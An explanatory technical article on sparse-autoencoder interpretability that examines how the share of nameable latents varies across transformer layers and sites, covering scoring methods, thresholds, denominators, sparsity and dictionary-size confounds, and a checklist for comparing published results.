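# How the share of nameable sparse-autoencoder latents varies by layer and model site

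## Latents, layers and sites in a transformer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each vector of activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each entry in the list is called a latent. A latent is active on only some text, and a person or a second language model can often read that text and give the latent a short name, such as "text in Arabic script". For other latents, nobody finds an accurate description. The share of latents that can be named varies with the model and the SAE. Several studies report that it also varies with where in the model the SAE takes its input, but they disagree about how.

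Many papers call these units "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), the report on a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "feature" for the concepts that a model supposedly represents and "latent" for what an SAE has learned. The distinction is useful because the two may not coincide.

### From token to prediction

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "suspects, aged 16 to". The model starts by looking up a vector for the last token, "to". This vector, called the embedding, identifies the word but contains no information about suspects or ages.

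The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 Small and 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, several heads work in parallel and copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The other part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a wide band of neurons that transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds its output to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps as

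$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\right)$$

where $x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)}$ is one token's vector on entering layer $l$ and $h$ runs over the heads. (Each head also takes in the vectors of the earlier tokens, which the shorthand here leaves out, along with the rescaling that most models apply before each part.) The Pythia models, a common choice in SAE research, run the two parts side by side, so their MLPs read $x_{\text{pre}}$ instead of $x_{\text{mid}}$.

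Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts it into next-token scores, or logits. In the example, a good model should give "17" a high score. It can only do that reliably if some head has moved information about "16" from that token's position to that of "to", because the MLPs process each position separately.

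### Early, middle and late layers

Papers on SAEs usually number layers from zero, so layer 0 is the first layer after the embedding. The same layer number can mean a different depth in different models. Layer 9 is three quarters of the way up GPT-2 Small but only about a fifth of the way up Gemma 2 9B, where Lieberum and colleagues chose it as the earliest of the three layers on which they trained their widest dictionaries for that model. Dividing the layer number by the number of layers gives a relative depth, which is the safer axis for a plot. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor release for the Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) chose their most heavily covered layers by relative depth, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85%.

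"Early", "middle" and "late" have no agreed boundaries. Dividing a model into thirds is a workable default, and would split GPT-2 Small into layers 0–3, 4–7 and 8–11. Kissane and colleagues instead place early heads in layers 0–3 and middle heads in layers 4–9, which leaves only layers 10 and 11 as late. A dip in the share of nameable latents at layers 8 and 9 would therefore count as late under the first scheme and middle under the second, so two papers with the same data could appear to contradict each other.

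### Where an SAE takes its input

Within a layer, researchers read activations at three kinds of site: the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Each of these names is used for more than one vector.

The residual stream can be read at three points in each layer. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, a documentation page for TransformerLens, a widely used library for extracting activations, gives their older names as `resid_pre` (before the layer), `resid_mid` (between attention and MLP) and `resid_post` (after the layer). The output of layer 4 is the input to layer 5, so an SAE labelled "layer 5, resid_pre" has the same input as one labelled "layer 4, resid_post". Overlooking this shifts a depth profile by one layer.

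An SAE for attention can read activations before or after the output matrix $W_O$, which turns the combined head outputs into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Kissane and colleagues read before it, concatenating the head outputs into one vector so that they can see which heads contribute to each latent. They expect to find the same latents after $W_O$ because it is a linear map. This is plausible but not guaranteed. An SAE trained before $W_O$ is penalized equally for errors of the same size in any direction, including directions that $W_O$ shrinks almost to nothing, so it may use latents to represent activity that barely reaches the rest of the model.

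A site's label is not enough to identify the vector an SAE uses. In Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* model repository, the `attn_out` folder holds SAEs that, according to McDougall and colleagues, take their input before $W_O$. The TransformerLens page lists a similarly named hook, `attn.hook_out`, as the residual stream after attention.

SAEs can be trained on an MLP's hidden neurons or on its output. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the activations of the hidden neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*, while both Gemma Scope releases use the MLP's output vector. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues note, so the matrix that maps the neurons to the output has to discard some directions. A latent learned on the hidden neurons can lie along a discarded direction and have no effect downstream.

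| Vector | Usual label | Who trains SAEs on it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a layer | `resid_post` | Lieberum and colleagues; McDougall and colleagues |
| Head outputs, joined, before $W_O$ | `attn_out` in Gemma Scope 2 | Kissane and colleagues; Lieberum and colleagues; McDougall and colleagues |
| MLP hidden neurons | "MLP activations" | Bricken and colleagues |
| MLP output, after normalisation | `mlp_out` | Lieberum and colleagues; McDougall and colleagues |

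### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. Given an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, the encoder computes how active each of $M$ latents is, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from those values:

$$f(x) = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction latent $i$ detects, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. Some SAEs, including those in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), use one matrix for both encoding and decoding, so the two directions are identical. The function $\sigma$ keeps activations from going negative. The early papers use a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. TopK SAEs keep only the $K$ largest values, and JumpReLU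 SAEs, which both Gemma Scope releases use, zero out anything below a threshold learned separately for each latent.

Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S\left(f(x)\right)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity among the latents. Cunningham and colleagues define $S$ as the L1 norm, the sum of the activations, while Lieberum and colleagues use the number of active latents. Without the penalty, the SAE could reproduce $x$ using hundreds of latents at once, and we would have little reason to expect any one of them to mean something. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Raw activations can differ in size by orders of magnitude between layers or sites, so Lieberum and colleagues rescale them to a common size before training. Otherwise the same $\lambda$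 would favour sparsity much more strongly at some sites than at others.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. At an L0 of 20, roughly one latent in 800 is active on an average token in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the smallest size in the first Gemma Scope release. Google's repository groups its SAEs by target L0 into small (10–20), medium (30–60) and large (60–150).

The researcher chooses the dictionary's size, or width, $M$, which is the total number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. In a wider dictionary, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones. A layer therefore has no fixed number of latents, and any nameable share is a fraction of the latents in one dictionary, trained at a chosen width and L0.

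### One latent up close

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer. One of the latents they examined in detail, number 3450 in a dictionary of 4,096, responds to Arabic script. Arabic-script tokens make up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share is only 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The latent's effects on the output also fit this label. When active, it raises the scores of Arabic characters and of the byte fragments that spell them, and setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens.

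The name is still slightly too broad. In a random sample of text, the latent did not fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", and a different latent fired in exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues also say they picked this case because it was easy to analyse.

The fragment about the suspects shows a different kind of latent. Kissane and colleagues describe it as "16 came before, add 1", and the token it promotes most is "17". Someone who looked only at the word "to" could not name the latent, because its name comes from an earlier token together with the prediction that follows.

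### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. Its input is the vector that enters the MLP, and its training goal is to match the vector that the MLP puts out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - TC(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

Here $z(x)$ holds the latent activations and $TC(x)$ is the decoder's output. A transcoder approximates the MLP's computation using a much wider hidden layer in which few units are active at once, whereas an SAE on the MLP output decomposes only the result of that computation. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) interprets a transcoder latent as meaning that the MLP contains some computation related to a given concept. Skip transcoders add a direct linear path from input to output, so the latents don't have to account for the linear part of the MLP's behavior. Cross-layer transcoders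 let a latent contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers as well.

Transcoders complicate comparisons between sites. The text that activates a transcoder latent depends only on its encoder, which takes the MLP's input. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore compared their transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP inputs. Comparing them with SAEs trained on MLP outputs would have changed both the site and the training goal.

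### Why the share might differ, and why it matters

Latents are usually expected to vary with depth because of the token's path through the model. Near the embedding, a latent has little to respond to besides the token itself, and near the unembedding, it mostly prepares a prediction. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), a study of models that route each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, tells the language model that writes its descriptions to expect this pattern: shallow layers hold latents for specific tokens and surface patterns, middle layers hold abstract ones, and deep layers hold latents that shape the next token. It adds that neither the activating text nor the promoted tokens usually settle the meaning of an abstract latent. These instructions are sensible for getting good descriptions, but because the model was told to expect the pattern, its descriptions are poor evidence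 that the pattern exists.

On this picture, latents in later layers should be harder to name from activating text alone. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that late latents may be more complex because they build on earlier ones, and that their effect on the output may often explain them best. They also suggest that SAEs themselves may work less well in later layers. But many practitioners believe the middle layers are the easiest to interpret. *Chessformer* (2026), which trained a transcoder on two middle layers of a chess-playing model, describes the preference for medium-depth layers as common practice and gives this belief as the reason. The two expectations are hard to reconcile, and because researchers tend to train on middle layers, there is less evidence from early and late layers to decide between them.

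The share of nameable latents may also vary by site. Elhage and colleagues expected the residual stream to be unusually hard to read, because it has to carry so much information. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. An attention or MLP output contains only one layer's contribution, so it might be simpler. But attention moves information between tokens, so its latents may depend on text far from where they fire. There is also reason to expect the residual stream to change more gradually with depth than the other two sites, because information stays in it until a layer removes it. An SAE at layer 20 may therefore find latents for information that layer 3 wrote.

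McDougall and colleagues hope that SAEs will help auditors check whether a model reasons faithfully or pursues hidden goals. An auditor who finds a high nameable share in one middle layer of the residual stream does not know whether the share is also high at other layers and sites. If unnamed latents clustered at one site, an audit that relied on named latents would miss the same part of the computation every time, whereas an even scatter would only make the audit less complete overall.

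Understanding a layer also takes more than naming its latents. Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful decomposition: people can say when each latent is active, they can say what it does downstream, and the latents together account for much of what the layer does. A dictionary can have a name for every latent and still fail the third condition, because no latent represents what the SAE fails to reconstruct. How much this failure matters depends on the site. Lieberum and colleagues point out that one sublayer's output is usually a small fraction of the residual stream, so even a large error in it disturbs later layers only slightly, while a large error in the residual stream itself seriously damages the model's predictions.

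## Defining the nameable share and making the comparison fair

The nameable share of a dictionary is a fraction:

$$\text{nameable share} = \frac{\text{latents whose description passes a stated test}}{\text{latents in a stated total}}$$

Reporting a nameable share requires choosing a test for whether a latent is nameable, a total to divide by, and a sample of text and latents. Comparing shares also requires choosing a set of dictionaries. Any of these choices can move the share by around ten percentage points. When a choice affects some layers or sites more than others, it produces a difference that is easy to mistake for a property of the model.

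### The test a name must pass

The simplest test is to have a person read snippets of text on which a latent is active, compare them with a proposed description, and answer yes, maybe or no. The nameable share then depends on how the researcher counts the maybes. If raters say yes to 50 latents in a hundred, maybe to 25 and no to 25, the share is 75% if the maybes count as passes, 50% if they count as failures and 67% if they are dropped. If the maybes are concentrated in one part of the model, this choice changes the shape of the depth profile (the share plotted against layer number) as well as its height.

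Raters also differ in strictness. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three interpretability experts to sort latents by whether their descriptions were accurate. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they differed mainly in how readily they accepted a description. If one rater handles the early layers and another the late ones, their difference in strictness will look like a difference between layers. Each rater should therefore see latents from every layer in random order, without the layer number. One of the three experts found surface patterns easier to overlook than patterns of meaning, so human raters won't necessarily favour early layers for their token-level patterns.

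Human rating is too slow for dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an automated pipeline that several later studies reuse. They ran Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens from the RedPajama-v2 corpus, in batches of 256 tokens, and recorded when each latent was active. For each latent they studied, they gave 40 snippets where it was active to Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote a short description. A scorer (the same model with a different prompt) then used the description to make predictions about 100 active and 100 inactive snippets. The active ones included ten from each tenth of the latent's activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

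Three scores are common. In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the latent is on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. In detection, the scorer predicts which whole snippets activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a snippet are the ones that activate the latent. Detection and fuzzing scores are accuracies, so guessing gets about 0.5 when half the examples are positive.

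The same description can score well on one measure and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a layer 8 latent, active on words like "is", that the explainer summarised as verbs linking a subject to additional information. Its fuzzing score was 0.90, because a marked "is" clearly fits the description, but its detection score was 0.43, because nearly any snippet contains such a verb. If latents for common tokens are concentrated in early layers, those layers will score higher on fuzzing than on detection. Another layer 8 latent, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise the addresses but could not predict which parts of them activate the latent. Simulation therefore gives low scores to latents with a clear subject but an irregular set of active tokens. None of the three measures matches human judgement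 closely, with rank correlations on 81 descriptions of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Snippet length can also favour some layers over others. The explainer received 32-token snippets, which are long enough to show that a latent is active on "to" after an age. They are too short for a latent that is active throughout a document because the first paragraph identified it as a contract. The explainer would get 40 snippets with nothing visibly in common. Paulo and colleagues expected to miss such latents and left them for later work. These latents may be more common at the attention output and in middle and late layers than near the embedding, because only attention brings in earlier text. If so, short snippets lower the nameable share in those places and barely affect the early layers. Slightly longer or shorter snippets made little difference to the median score,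 but a median can stay the same while a minority of latents goes unnamed.

The choice of inactive snippets may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so random inactive snippets seldom contain the token that a latent responds to. Suppose a latent is active on "bank" only in text about rivers. The description "the word bank" is wrong, but it will pass because hardly any of the inactive snippets contain the word. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random snippets cannot distinguish a latent for a token from a latent for that token in a particular context. This matters little in a layer where most latents respond to the token alone. In deeper layers, it may allow many incomplete descriptions to pass and hide a fall in the nameable share. A stricter test would use inactive snippets that contain the same token, or snippets that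 activate a latent with a similar decoder direction.

### From scores to shares

A score only becomes a share once someone sets a threshold. For the Gemma 2 9B residual-stream dictionaries with 131,072 latents, Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.74 and quartiles of 0.63 and 0.85. Each of those values, used as a threshold, gives a different share from the same data:

| Detection threshold | Share of scored latents that pass | Random descriptions that would pass |
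|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 75% | about 11% |
| 0.74 | 50% | under 1% |
| 0.85 | 25% | almost none |

The last column is an estimate that assumes the scores of random descriptions follow a bell curve. Their median was 0.51, with quartiles of 0.45 and 0.58. The estimate suggests that 0.63 is a rather generous threshold. Latents from an SAE with random weights scored slightly higher, with a median of 0.54 and an upper quartile of 0.59, so a threshold much below 0.6 would also pass many of these untrained latents.

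The choice of threshold can change which of two layers has the larger nameable share. For example, one layer might have quartile scores of 0.68, 0.74 and 0.80, and another 0.60, 0.74 and 0.88. At a threshold of 0.68, the first layer's share is 75% and the second's is about 61%, using linear interpolation between quartiles. At 0.80, the shares are 25% and about 39%. A plot of medians would show no difference, because both layers have a median of 0.74. A careful study therefore reports shares at several thresholds or the full distribution for each layer.

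Thresholds also don't carry over from one scoring procedure to another. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, uses a form of detection with 14 snippets per latent, ten of them random. For a rare latent, a judge that marks no snippet as active is usually right about those ten and scores 10/14, or 71%. A score of 0.74, which is respectable in the procedure of Paulo and colleagues, is therefore close to worthless here. Scores are also multiples of 1/14, so every threshold between 0.72 and 0.78 gives the same share.

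How much a judge can score without a useful description also depends on how often the latent is active. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, specify the same procedure: each snippet has 21 tokens and counts as active if any token exceeds 1% of the latent's highest recorded activation. A latent active on one token in a thousand will be active in about 2% of random snippets, while one active on a tenth of all tokens will be active in up to 89% if its activations are spread evenly. For the second latent, the judge who marks nothing scores about 8%, and a judge who marks everything scores about 92%. The score available without a useful description therefore differs between a layer with many dense latents (those active on a large fraction of tokens, commonly 10% or more) and a layer with few.

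### What counts as the total

The denominator can be every latent in the dictionary or only the live ones, those active at least a stated number of times on the sample text. The two counts differ greatly in wide dictionaries. In the 131,072-latent dictionaries of Paulo and colleagues, an average of 30% of latents per layer were active 200 times or fewer in 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active.

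Suppose a study scores only latents that are active more than 200 times, and 60% of those pass. As a share of live latents, the result is 60%. As a share of all latents it is

$$0.60 \times (1 - 0.30) = 0.42,$$

or 42%, if every unscored latent counts as unnamed. If every unscored latent were secretly nameable, the share would be 72%. The study has no evidence about where in that range the truth lies. Neither denominator is wrong, but they answer different questions. Someone who wants to know how easily people can read the latents that turn up in ordinary text should use live latents. Someone auditing a dictionary for anything it might contain needs the figure for all latents, along with the number that nobody could score.

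Dividing by all latents, including those too rare to score, can make the nameable share differ between layers even when the pass rate among scored latents is the same. If 60% of scored latents pass in each of two layers, but 10% of latents are too rare to score in one layer and 50% in the other, the nameable shares are 54% and 30%. A reader needs the count of rare latents for each layer, because an average of 30% too rare to score doesn't show whether they are spread evenly.

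Some filters change the denominator less visibly. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which scores latents at four depths with the procedure of Karvonen and colleagues, discards any latent that has no activity left to test once its strongest activations are set aside. It starts with more than 100 candidates per group so that 100 remain after filtering. This keeps the sample size constant, but the scores describe only latents that pass the filter. If one depth has more latents that activate on only a handful of snippets, it loses more of them. These latents could be very easy to name (if they activate on a single repeated licence notice, for example) or impossible to name, so the direction of the error is unknown.

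### Sampling text and latents

Which latents count as live depends on the text. When Paulo and colleagues replaced RedPajama-v2 with the Pile, a closer match to the SAEs' training data, the proportion of latents active fewer than 200 times fell from 30% to 15%, and the proportion never active fell from 15% to 1%. With the 60% pass rate from the example above, that change alone would raise the share of all latents that pass from 42% to 51%. The change of text affected the scores less than it affected the number of live latents. The median score among scored latents was 0.74 on RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 on the Pile.

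Shorter text batches also leave more latents inactive. In batches of 256 tokens, 15% of latents were never active, compared with 5% in the 1,024-token contexts used in training. Some of the missing latents may need a long run of earlier text to activate. If so, a study that collects activations in short batches would count them as dead before the 32-token snippets could hide them.

Whether a latent counts as nameable can depend on which examples the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues describe two latents for which different choices worked better. For a latent that responds to "buffer" and related words, the strongest examples led to a description that was too narrow and had a detection score of 0.74, while examples from the whole activation range gave 0.93. For a latent about food and leftovers, the strongest examples gave 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague description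 about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. Across many latents, the wider range did a little better. The choice of examples also matters in testing, because a study that scores only the strongest activations will pass latents whose weaker activations don't fit the name. The Arabic-script latent from the previous section is an example, since its name fits its strong activations far better than its weakest ones.

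The number of latents scored per layer limits how small a difference between layers anyone can detect. Paulo and colleagues scored about 300 descriptions per layer for their depth profile. If the true share is 50% in both layers, two samples of 300 latents will often differ by several percentage points by chance, and a gap below about eight points is within the usual 95% margin. With the 1,000 latents per dictionary that Karvonen and colleagues use, the margin is about four points. These margins account only for the random choice of latents. A second dictionary trained on the same layer from a different random start might have a different share, and measuring that variation requires more than one dictionary per layer.

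### Matching the dictionaries

Even with one test and one sample, the dictionaries may differ in ways unrelated to depth. Size is the easiest difference to check. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability scores generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, across all the kinds of SAE they tested. Paulo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B, where the median detection score was 0.70 with 16,384 latents and 0.74 with 131,072. If the threshold for nameable is 0.74, half the latents in the larger dictionaries are nameable, compared with about 39% in the smaller ones, estimated by straight-line interpolation between the quartiles. A study that used the larger size at one layer and the smaller size at another could therefore report an 11-point difference between layers that was due to dictionary size.

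The comparison in this example depends on which latents are in the denominator. About 10% of latents in the narrow dictionaries were active fewer than 200 times, compared with 30% in the wide ones. If only the remaining latents were scored, the nameable share of all latents is about 35% in both, and width no longer raises the share. The wide dictionary still has far more nameable latents because it has eight times as many latents in total.

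Comparisons also need to account for L0. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, at one middle layer in each of three models, and varied L0 from about 50 to 820. Interpretability was strongest at the lower L0 values. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* found a similar pattern at much lower L0 values.

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, two common designs, tended to score worse with 128 active latents than with 32. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) proposes training a single SAE for many levels of sparsity at once, but that design scored almost the same at both settings. *CE-Bench* (2025), which tries to predict interpretability scores without a language-model judge, came closer to the scores of Karvonen and colleagues after subtracting a term for sparsity. L0 clearly affects the scores,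 but the size of its effect depends on the kind of SAE, so no standard correction exists.

L0 often varies between layers in published dictionaries. In the 131,072-latent set of Paulo and colleagues, it ranges from 30 to 66, and neighbouring layers can differ sharply. Layers 12, 13 and 14, for example, have values of 52, 30 and 56. Suppose, for illustration, that depth had no effect and that the share fell by five points for every ten added to L0. If layer 12 had a share of 50%, layer 13 would have 61% and layer 14 would have 48%, so a plot would show a convincing peak at layer 13 caused entirely by L0. L0 can also differ between sites. At layer 23, the 16,384-latent dictionaries have an L0 of 73 for the MLP output and 35 for the residual stream.

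Even at the same L0, reconstruction error may be larger at one layer than at another. Equalising the error instead usually means letting L0 vary. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at several values of L0 between 20 and 200 when comparing methods, and the same design works for layers. If one layer has a higher nameable share than another at every L0, a difference in L0 can't be the cause. If the curves of nameable share against L0 cross, the order of the layers depends on sparsity.

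Firing frequency is harder to handle, since it may be part of the real difference between layers. Say that in both of two layers people can name 80% of the rare latents and 20% of the frequent ones. If rare latents make up 90% of the first layer and 60% of the second, the shares are 74% and 56%. The 18-point gap is real, but latents of equal frequency are equally nameable in the two layers. To separate the two effects, sort latents into frequency bands and give every layer the same mix of bands:

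$$\text{adjusted share}_\ell = \sum_b w_b \, p_{\ell,b}$$

where $p_{\ell,b}$ is the share in band $b$ of layer $\ell$, and the weights $w_b$ are the same for all layers and add up to 1. In this example the adjusted shares are equal. Reporting them next to the unadjusted shares shows how much of the gap comes from the mix.

Matching latents on frequency within a single band can hide a difference in interpretability. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, compared latents that were stable across conditions with unstable ones of the same frequency and found no difference in interpretability. But the matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable, so the comparison could hardly have shown a difference. A comparison between layers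 of a language model could have the same problem if it matches latents on frequency and keeps only the band where the layers overlap.

Training data and training length should also be the same. An SAE trained on code and tested on news will have more latents that look dead, as the switch from RedPajama-v2 to the Pile suggests. Releases that cover a whole model usually train every SAE the same way, so mismatches are mostly a risk when someone assembles a profile from several papers. Karvonen and colleagues train all their SAEs on the same data in the same order. They found that many of their measures made most of their gains in the first 50 million training tokens and kept improving slowly up to 500 million, and they suggest that larger dictionaries in particular may benefit from longer training.

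### Latents without a pattern and explainers that miss one

A latent can fail a test because its activations have nothing in common or because the explainer missed what they share. Changing the examples was enough to make the food latent above pass after it had failed. If late-layer failures are mostly due to the explainer, a better one will raise the late-layer share, and the drop is weak evidence about the latents themselves. No explainer will raise the share if the activations have nothing in common.

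Kim and colleagues designed their system to tell these cases apart and applied it to all 16,384 latents of a residual-stream dictionary at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each latent, the experts saw 20 active snippets, three descriptions by different language models, and each description's detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. (The embedding score measures how much more similar the description is to active snippets than to inactive ones.) The experts first compared pairs of similar latents, looking for concepts that the SAE had divided arbitrarily. In one such pair, one latent was for words beginning with "sta", except "state", and the other was for "state". Each had an accurate description, and the split was noticeable only when an expert read the two together. Next, the experts judged whether the descriptions of the remaining latents fit. When the descriptions didn't fit, the experts labeled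 the latent "Noisy Activation" (no coherent pattern), "Missed Syntax" (a surface pattern that the explainers overlooked) or "Missed Context" (an overlooked topic or tone).

Each expert gave a final label to between 85 and 106 latents by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest:

| Outcome | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
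| No coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Pattern missed by the explainers | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Arbitrary split | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

On these figures, perfect explainers would raise the nameable share by only five to nine percentage points, and most of the unnamed latents would stay unnamed. But the classifier is a weak point in this estimate. Kim and colleagues checked the labels against a reference set of 233 latents that one author had labelled with a language model's help. The hand labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights every category equally and has a maximum of 1. The classifier's labels scored between 0.23 and 0.29, partly because the reference set had many ambiguous cases. The hand labels still support the same conclusion, since the experts chose "no coherent pattern" 61 times and a missed pattern 20 times.

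Work by Paulo and colleagues provides some outside support. Human-written descriptions of 100 latents had a median detection score of 0.74, the same as those written by Llama 3.1 70B. The human descriptions scored higher on simulation (0.36 compared with 0.29), so the explainer may still miss detail about exactly where a latent is active.

A score threshold is a poor way to find incoherent latents. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with their system's default thresholds, they correctly identified only 10% of the latents with no coherent pattern and put 58% of them in the well-explained group. The threshold for a good description was an average score of 0.35, which is below chance, so a stricter threshold would have put fewer of them in that group. Even so, a nameable share based only on scores probably includes latents that an expert would reject.

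Kim and colleagues note that the "no coherent pattern" category may also include latents with several unrelated patterns and latents whose meaning lies in their effect on the output. If the second kind is more common near the unembedding, late layers will seem noisier than they are. The paper's results cover a single layer, so they can't show whether the ratio of incoherent latents to latents with missed patterns changes with depth.

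Intruder detection takes less compute and needs no description of the latent. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a language model reads five snippets and has to pick out the one that doesn't activate the latent. Guessing succeeds one time in five. The active snippets in each trial come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so the test can show whether a latent is coherent only when strongly active. A latent that passes this test but has a low detection score probably has a pattern that the explainer missed. A latent that fails both has no pattern that the language model can find in the snippets. Running both tests at every layer would show which kind of failure becomes more common with depth.

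Intruder detection also needs a threshold. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 61 of 141 latents did better than chance by a standard statistical test, but it treats that criterion as too weak and requires an accuracy of at least 0.5 instead.

### A checklist for published comparisons

1. Which test did the researchers use, and what would a random or empty description score on it? Check that this floor is similar at every layer.
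2. Does the paper give shares or average scores? If shares, see whether the order of the layers survives a different threshold, or a different treatment of "maybe".
3. How long were the snippets, and did the inactive ones include the token that the latent responds to?
4. Does the denominator include dead and rare latents? Look for the number excluded at each layer, and recompute the share with those latents counted as unnamed.
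5. What text did the researchers use to find active latents, how much of it, and in what batch length? Compare it with the SAE's training data.
6. How many latents did they score per layer, and did they choose them at random? With 300 per layer, treat a gap of less than eight points as possible noise.
7. Do the dictionaries have the same size, design and training data?
8. What is the L0 at each layer and site? If a peak or dip in the profile coincides with a jump in L0, suspect the L0 first.
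9. Does the difference remain among latents of similar firing frequency?
10. Did anyone check whether the failures have a pattern that the explainer missed, and did they check at more than one depth?
11. Do the layer numbers and site labels refer to the same vectors in both of the things under comparison?

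## Measuring the share layer by layer from the text that activates each latent

Three studies published between 2023 and 2025 scored latents at every layer of a model, and the scores change with depth in two different ways. In Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, latents become harder to name towards the output. In Gemma 2 9B, a far larger model, the first few layers score lowest and the later ones all score about the same. The studies also differ in site, dictionary size and scoring, so the difference could come from the models or the methods.

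| | Cunningham and colleagues | Kissane and colleagues | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M, 6 layers | GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | Gemma 2 9B, 42 layers |
| Site | Residual stream | Attention output, before $W_O$ | Residual stream |
| Latents per dictionary | 1,024 | 24,576 (49,152 at layers 5 and 7) | 131,072 |
| Latents scored per layer | 150 | 30 | About 300 |
| Judge | GPT-3.5 | Two of the authors | Llama 3.1 70B |
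| Measure | Simulation | Yes or no, by hand | Fuzzing and detection |
| Early layers | Largest advantage over other methods | 89% nameable | Lowest scores |
| Late layers | Almost no advantage | 70% nameable | Same as the middle |

### Scores that fall with depth in two small models

For each Pythia-70M latent, GPT-4 read five of the 20 text fragments that activated it most strongly and wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to simulate the latent on ten fragments, five with strong activations and five random ones in which the latent's activation varied at least a little. Cunningham and colleagues applied the same procedure to the model's own coordinate axes, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA).

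In the early layers, the SAE's latents scored far above these alternatives. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in layer 5, the last, they scored barely higher than the alternatives. Scoring on random fragments alone lowered the scores, but the latents still came out ahead, again mostly in the early layers. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on including each latent's strongest examples.

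An advantage in average score can shrink because late latents score lower or because the other directions score higher, so it doesn't measure the nameable share. Measuring the share would also require a threshold, which is awkward to choose for simulation scores. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. A threshold of 0.3 passes three of them and a threshold of 0.5 passes two. Both reject the latent that scored 0.19, although its description, "legal terms and court case references", looks usable.

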